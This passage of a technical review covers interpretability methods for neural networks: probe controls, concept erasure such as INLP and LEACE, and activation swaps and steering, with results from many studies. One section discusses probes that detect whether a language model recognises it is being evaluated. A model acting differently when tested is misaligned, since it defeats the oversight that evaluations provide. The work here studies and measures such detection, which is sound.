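| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

For the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to send. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight designs, while ranking them by description length gave the right order for all ten.

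Description-length probing addresses the concern about overpowerful probes better than selectivity does, because it needs no search for the right probe size. It does not protect against correlates. If the positive examples all share a format that is easy to detect, sending their labels will take very few bits.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and trained a linear probe on the result. The probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as a probe on the trained layers. Finding which word each word depends on requires more context, and on this task the probe on the untrained network scored 79.9%, against 89.7% for a probe on ELMo's first layer.

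Probes can do worse against controls outside language. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network that generates candidate drug molecules. Probes on an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score for every chemical property tested. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. But only the trained network could generate molecules that were both synthesizable and highly rated, so the probe scores did not reflect what training had achieved.

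Linear probes do well on random networks because a random mixture of the inputs keeps much of their information, and a wide layer gives the probe many mixtures to combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows this in a simulation with known hidden variables. As the random networks became wider, linear probes recovered the variables almost perfectly, but only about 20% of the variance in the activations was a linear function of those variables. Checking how well the variables predict the activations, as well as the reverse, can therefore expose a random representation when the whole layer is supposed to represent a few variables. This check is less useful for a single feature in a language model, because the feature may matter even if it explains little of the variance.

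A single untrained copy may also be unusual, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained network with 100 random ones, which gives a distribution for a significance test. In the small language model Pythia-160m, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The final layers beat the random networks with a z-score of about 25, although the study describes the improvement across layers as slight. A z-score this high shows that the difference is not due to chance, but the difference can still be small.

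*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) instead reports the size of the improvement as a share of what full retraining achieves:

(frozen network − untrained network) / (fully retrained network − untrained network)

A score of 0 means that the pretrained layers are no better than random ones, and 1 means that retraining them adds nothing.

Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks shows whether training made a feature easier to decode, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a word's identity can be decoded from an untrained network, but a trained language model could hardly work without it.

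### Decoding a property the task does not need

Training can also leave a property decodable when the task gives the network no reason to use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

One set of control datasets comes from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The tense dataset keeps only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every example, so it cannot help a network choose between the three answers (entailment, contradiction or neutral). In similar datasets, every subject, or every direct object, is singular. For comparison, the same networks were trained on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

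They then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer on separate sentences in which the property did vary. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table gives the probes' accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence.

| Property | Varied during the network's training | Constant during the network's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
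| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Making the property useless barely changed how well the probes could decode it. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial word vectors and ordinary MultiNLI data, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and again accuracy hardly depended on whether tense had varied. It was 63.8% and 63.1% in the smaller matched datasets.

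Ravichander and colleagues identified tense with an automatic parser, and their method agreed with the standard labels in only about 89% of cases. The control datasets therefore probably still contained some present-tense sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether a probe can detect information that a network doesn't need. The network read two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, and the network solved the task perfectly, but a probe could detect whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information.

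These experiments show that a probe can decode a property with high accuracy even when the network did not need that property for its task. The trained networks may still have used it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might answer differently when given a present-tense one, and nobody tested whether changing the representation of tense would change the answers.

### Probes that read the format

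Tests with random labels or untrained networks cannot show whether a probe has learned a correlate of the intended feature. Checking this requires finding or building inputs where the correlate does not predict the feature.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two groups were similar in length, but most benchmark questions had a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests in that format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational prompts taken from a test dataset. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout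 rather than style.

Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut false alarms to 7.2%, and the new probe correctly classified all of the conversational test prompts. This shows that format alone no longer determined the probe's output. The results are weaker evidence that the probe detects evaluation awareness, because the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset that also supplied training examples.

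Some studies use a difference in mean activations as the direction instead of fitted weights. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) computed this difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that suggest normal use, presenting identical tasks with 36 combinations of wording. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Depending on the wording, larger models could appear either more or less aware of being tested.

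In the dataset used to score these directions, a classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on this dataset therefore cannot show that the directions detect anything beyond vocabulary, although they may do so.

Noël also adapted the control task to this method. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in a pair, the control direction is the average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs remove the direction's meaning but leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the published method takes the best result from all layers, which raises the score of even a meaningless direction.

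*Excess Separability* (2026) examines probes for detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark during training. It requires two controls. One uses random labels, and the other is the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of texts.

### Weak and strong decodability

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) name the distinction behind these tests in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new inputs from the same distribution as the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the correct value after someone changes the inputs the feature depends on.

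Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The feature was task progress, measured as the fraction of time remaining, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at completion. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.95. The probe also passed a control with shuffled labels, as did much larger probes.

They then kept the images but changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. A robot that has nearly finished with the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. The output probably depended on the images, not the instruction.

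Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second probe, at a deeper layer, on examples that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, though its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33, which they count as strong decodability. But the training and the test used the same kind of swap, so the result gives little evidence about correlates other than the one the swap broke.

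When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the named fruit and let the model act, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. So despite its failure, the first probe may have correctly tracked progress on the task the robot was actually performing. A changed-input test compares the probe's output with the value the researcher intended, but the network may be computing something else.

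None of these checks tests whether the network uses the direction, because they all leave the activations unchanged. They can rule out an overpowerful probe and the correlates the researcher thought to vary, but later layers might still not use the direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues did change the activations, moving them along the first probe's weights to simulate further progress. Probes at later layers did not detect the change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. However, they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, and took it from the probe whose predictions had not depended on the instruction.

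## Removing the probed direction

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by editing its activations until a linear probe can no longer predict the feature, then running the rest of the network on the edited activations. For example, if the network uses part of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the network apparently didn't need the information at that layer.

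A network's output can depend on a feature only if the activations that produce it contain information about that feature. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the methods below, conjectures that in general no feasible edit can hide a feature from every nonlinear probe without ruining the activations. Most erasure methods therefore remove only what a linear probe can recover.

### Projecting out the probe's weights

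The simplest edit subtracts an activation's component along some direction v:

h′ = h − [(v·h) / (v·v)] v

After v is projected out, a probe with weights v gives every input the same score, but other probes may still separate the classes. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the class means were (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best weights were (1, 2). Projecting out (1, 2) changes the difference between the class means from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2). A new probe with weights (2, −1) still classifies 90% of examples correctly, compared with 99% before the projection.

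As a side effect, the edit makes channel 2's average differ by 1.2 between the two classes, when it used to be the same in both. A component that reads only channel 2 did not use the feature before the edit, but now its input depends on the feature.

### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deal with the remaining probes by repeating the projection, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

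1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature.
2. Project the classifier's weights out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and continue until it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on gender in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

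The number of INLP rounds is poor evidence for Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. In the two-channel example, INLP would remove (1, 2) and then (2, −1), leaving nothing of the activation, even though the class means differ only along channel 1. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between class means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

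### Equal class means

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, so one projection can be enough.

The usual losses for training probes, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex, so the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at the average score. A linear probe's average loss on a class is therefore never lower than its loss on that class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best probe that gives every input the same score. Conversely, if two class means differ, shifting the weights slightly from zero along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

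Many edits make the class means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It whitens the activations, finds the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no feature, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the overall mean, Δμ is the mean difference and w holds the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus measures the feature with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

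The table compares the edits on the two-channel example, where an activation is (x₁, x₂).

| Edit | Edited activation | Difference between class means | Best new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the weights (1, 2) | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | (2.4, −1.2) | 90% | 0.53 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.42 |
| Project out the mean difference (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.27 |
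| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.67 |

LEACE changes the activations less than the mean projection does because it preserves the noise that channels 1 and 2 share. It replaces channel 1 with the best guess of its value from channel 2 instead of setting it to zero.

The theorem concerns a probe's loss, and other measures, such as accuracy, can still reveal the feature. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But a threshold at 0.5 would classify 83% of examples correctly if the classes were equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal.

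The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. The researchers applied INLP to BERT's final layer, passed the edited activations to the word-prediction step and measured the accuracy of the predictions. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94% of the time.

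"Amnesic Probing" included two controls. One removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, because any large edit may lower accuracy. The other supplied the correct labels for the property as extra inputs and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, labels returned |
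|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

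Probes could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero (absolute value about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since with only six properties a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The effects are also hard to compare across properties, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions for grammatical role and only 22 for phrase ends.

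The specific errors are more informative than overall accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (words like "the"), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Such errors would be expected if the model had lost part-of-speech information, but not necessarily if it had been damaged more generally.

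### Smaller edits, smaller effects

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with more precise methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the random-direction control in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was again 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
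|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, since removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions it found. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three, but their effects were much smaller. For coarse part of speech, the drop was 32 points with INLP in Elazar and colleagues' study and only 4 with LEACE. BERT does seem to use these properties, but most of the damage from INLP probably came from losing other information.

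Passing the control is also easier when the edit is small. For coarse part of speech, the newer methods removed 12 directions, and removing 12 random directions out of 768 hardly affects anything. A stricter control would remove directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the removed ones, or the directions for an unrelated label.

### An effect without use

Even a well-controlled effect can mislead if the edit removes a correlated feature along with the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how this happens with a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using gender.

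Suppose each activation has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and the two are correlated in the data. A gender probe could reach 100% accuracy from the gender coordinate alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may still put some weight on profession if it maximises the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If profession helps separate those examples, a little weight on it widens the margin.

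Suppose the probe's weights are 1 for the profession coordinate and 2 for the gender coordinate. Two people have the same profession coordinate, 0.5, but their gender coordinates are 2 and −2. Projecting out (1, 2) changes their profession coordinates to −0.4 and 1.2. A classifier that uses the sign of the profession coordinate now assigns them different professions, although it assigned them the same one before.

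Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on data in which the erased concept never varied, so training gave them no reason to use it. One was trained to detect whether a sentence contradicted another, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. Amnesic probing would have wrongly treated this as evidence that the classifier relied on negation. A comparison with random directions would probably not reveal the mistake, because removing them is unlikely to remove the correlated feature.

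LEACE does less collateral damage, but it can't avoid this problem. Take the earlier example in which a statement's truth and length have one coordinate each and agree in 80% of cases. Equal class means then require an edit to length as well. For an activation without noise, LEACE changes the length coordinate to about

0.95 × length − 0.57 × truth

Before the edit, this coordinate was 1 for all long statements. After the edit, it is 0.38 for true long statements and 1.53 for false ones. The edit could therefore change the output of a network that uses only length, and the experiment would appear to show that the network uses truth.

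The best remedy is to estimate the edit on data in which the two features vary independently. If no such data is available, an alternative is SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. It preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's label, so it can protect only properties that someone has thought to label.

### Use without an effect

Removing the probed direction may also leave a network's behavior unchanged even though the network uses the feature, for example because another direction encodes it too. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. A probe may put all its weight on the first coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) then halves the sum but does not change its sign, so every answer stays the same.

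LEACE removes both copies, because the mean difference includes every coordinate whose average changes with the feature. It does not remove copies at other token positions or in other layers unless it is applied there too.

The feature may also survive in nonlinear form, as gender did in the word vectors after INLP, and MLPs in later layers could still read it.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit has removed. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the edit was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was in the second half of the network. The word was visible in these runs, so later layers could probably recompute its part of speech from its identity. When the word was hidden, erasing part of speech from layer 2 left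 the later probes with only 33% to 42% accuracy.

*LEACE* counters such recovery with "concept scrubbing", which erases the feature from the input to every layer. The edits must be fitted in order, from first layer to last, because each one changes the activations that later layers produce. On LLaMA 13B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.66. Scrubbing with SAL, an older method that does not account for correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.26. Much of the apparent effect can therefore depend on the erasure method.

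These results are good evidence that the models need linearly readable information about part of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. For Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, above the 2.66 bits of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than one that uses no context. The repeated edits probably also produced activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

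### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal erasure removes all of the target feature and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on both requirements. They compute the scores with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit and on data in which the features vary independently.

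**Completeness** measures how far an edit achieves its aim for the target property. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should give all k possible values the same probability:

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × (distance between the probe's output and equal probabilities)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, a 50–50 output scores 1 and a completely certain one scores 0.

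**Selectivity** measures how little the edit affects another property:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's output for the other property) / (largest possible change)

Canby and colleagues use "selectivity" differently from Hewitt and Liang, whose selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low reliability because it is incomplete.

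The experiment tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys". Some methods erased the subject's number, while others reversed it. These are the final-layer scores from the February 2025 version of the paper, with each method at its most reliable setting.

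| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear change to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

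INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that after erasure the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries, had perfect completeness.

The comparison may be unfair to erasure. The validation probes were nonlinear, while INLP and RLACE remove only linear information. The probes had also never been trained on erased activations, so they had not learned to give equal probabilities for them. More fundamentally, Canby and colleagues suggest that because every English noun has number, an activation without it corresponds to no possible input. The network was not trained on such activations either, so its response to one may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

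The ranking of methods is not settled either. In the February version of their paper, Canby and colleagues concluded that erasing a feature was far less reliable than changing its value, and that the best linear method beat the nonlinear ones in the last three layers. In the abstract of the published version (December 2025), they omit the first conclusion and report that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. In both versions, they found that every method had a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and that more reliable edits had larger effects on the model's behaviour.

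### Necessary subspaces

If erasure changes the output in the way the feature implies, and neither random directions nor known correlates explain the change, the output depended on something in the removed subspace at that layer, though not necessarily on the direction the probe found.

Suppose again that two coordinates both record whether a statement is true, but now the probe reads only the first and the network reads only the second. LEACE equalises the class means in both, so the network's answers change. An experimenter could easily misattribute this change to the removal of the probe's direction, which the network never used.

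The same holds for any number of coordinates. After LEACE, *every* weighted sum of the activation has the same average in each class, so all the directions that could have predicted the feature lose their linear information about it, and the experiment cannot show which of them the network used. For a feature with many values, LEACE removes a subspace with many dimensions. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags, for example, removes 17 dimensions.

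Projecting out only the probe's weights is an unreliable test because it can leave a second copy of the feature intact and can disturb components that never used the feature, as it did with channel 2. Testing one particular direction takes a more targeted edit, such as replacing the activation's value along that direction with the value from another input.

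## Swapping and steering along a direction

Instead of removing what an activation holds along a direction, an experimenter can change it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually take v from the difference between two average activations and choose the strength α themselves. A swap, or interchange intervention, takes its size from a real input. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base activation's value along v with the source's value:

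Δh = (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Here v has length 1, and the part of the activation at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run. The rest of the network then runs on h_base + Δh. The method is also commonly called activation patching, especially when the experimenter replaces the whole activation.

### A three-coordinate example

Suppose a concept c is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A network turns each statement into the activation h = (c, c, 0), and its output is h₁ + h₃. The first coordinate carries c to the output. The second also equals c but has no effect on the output. The third is 0 for every input, but changing it directly would change the output.

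Take a false statement as the base, with activation (0, 0, 0), and a true one as the source, with activation (1, 1, 0).

| Swap along | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Probes with weights (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would all predict c perfectly, but swaps along these directions have no effect, the full effect and half the effect, respectively. The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the full effect even though half of that direction is inert. The partial effect of the swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 comes through h₃, a route the network never uses.

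The reason is that a swap's effect is a product. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, here (1, 1, 0), and let r be the output's gradient, which states how strongly the output responds to each coordinate, here (1, 0, 1). Then

effect = (v·Δ)(v·r)

The first factor measures how much the inputs differ along v, and the second measures how much the output responds to v. Both must be nonzero, but they can come from different components of v. For v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, the first factor comes from h₂ and the second from h₃.

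Steering needs only the second factor. Adding α to h₃ raises the output by α, just as adding α to h₁ does. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence that the network ordinarily uses a direction than a successful swap is.

### Learning a direction from swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method looks for directions along which swapping activations has a predicted effect.

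1. Write down an algorithm that might describe how the network solves its task, including its intermediate variables.
2. For a base and a source input, work out what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from the source.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network, along a candidate direction or subspace.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

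The score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Their main test used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose neither pair matches in the base and both match in the source, so the correct output for each input is "true". Replacing only the base's result for the first pair with the source's gives one match and one mismatch, so the algorithm predicts "false". The network therefore cannot pass this test by repeating its output for either input.

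In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, using eight dimensions for each variable. The best groups of individual neurons found by search reached only 60%. In the third layer, DAS scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy also stayed near chance in every layer for a hypothesized algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, so the method can reject a hypothesis. These are accuracies on the data used to learn the directions.

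Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't settle which variable a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split it into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an interchange accuracy of about 97%. The network had stored the two words separately, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. The same split failed in the object-matching network, which suggests that this network represented whether a pair matched.

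### Steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the effect of steering can never single out one vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that states how each of the model's output scores (logits) responds to each coordinate of the activation. For a small α,

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

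Now suppose some vector v₀ has no effect on any score, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

In the three-coordinate example, moving along (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, −1) leaves the output unchanged, so steering with (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) or (0, 0, 1) has the same effect, even though (0, 0, 1) has nothing to do with c. Swapping along these three directions, each scaled to length 1, has effects of 1, 0.6 and 0, respectively. But swaps don't distinguish every pair of directions, since (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both have the full effect.

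The algebra is correct, but it requires a single v₀ that has no effect on the output for any prompt. A language model has many more output scores than dimensions, so there may be no such vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that one exists, citing earlier work on overparameterised networks, and estimate the size of the inert space from how activations vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found noticeable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions.

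This estimate has two problems. It used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can vary around their average along at most 199 directions, regardless of the model. More importantly, the output can depend on a direction even if activations vary little along it. In the example, h₃ never varies, yet the output depends on it as much as on h₁.

Their main experiment covered five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then used classifiers to score the trait in text generated with v and in text generated with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaged over the traits, d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference.

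Such agreement means little unless v itself changed the scores substantially, because all vectors would be equivalent if steering had no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot scores at strengths from zero upwards, but their tables give no effect size for steering compared with no steering. Their result for sentiment in Llama raises doubt about whether steering had much effect there. The first principal component of the activations had a cosine of −0.54 with v, so the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the text they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. This would be expected if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

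The results for the next-token logits were different. The table shows how far the logits moved when the researchers applied v, and how much further they moved when the researchers added a random vector of the same length at right angles to v.

| Model and trait | Applying v | Adding the random vector | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 94% |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 105% |
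| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 54% |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 84% |

So steering did change the output, but the added vectors often changed it about as much, and they would have changed nothing if they were inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, which moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and for Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

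The experiments therefore show that random additions made little difference to the classifiers' scores, but not that they were equivalent to doing nothing. The general point doesn't depend on these experiments. Steering shows only what the output responds to, so any part of v that later layers ignore can be changed without affecting the result.

### Dormant pathways

The half-effect of (0, 1, 1)/√2 is an example of a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call a direction disconnected if changing it never affects the output, like h₂, and dormant if it could affect the output but hardly varies across real inputs, like h₃. When two inputs differ in the disconnected part, a swap along the sum of the two directions also changes the dormant part, which affects the output. In their own toy network, the dormant coordinate has twice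 the influence of the one the network uses, so the swap has the full effect.

They looked for this in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but as a whole it contributes little to the task.

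Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden layer of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each swap took its value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. They repeated the swap without the disconnected part of the direction. In the residual stream, where every direction can affect something, they kept only the part that can affect the three most important later heads.

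In the table, "preference lost" is the average reduction in the model's log odds for the right name over the wrong one, as a share of the original log odds. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

| What they swapped | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
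| MLP: whole hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole hidden layer, which transfers everything the MLP computed from the other sentence, slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the later heads' attention, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03.

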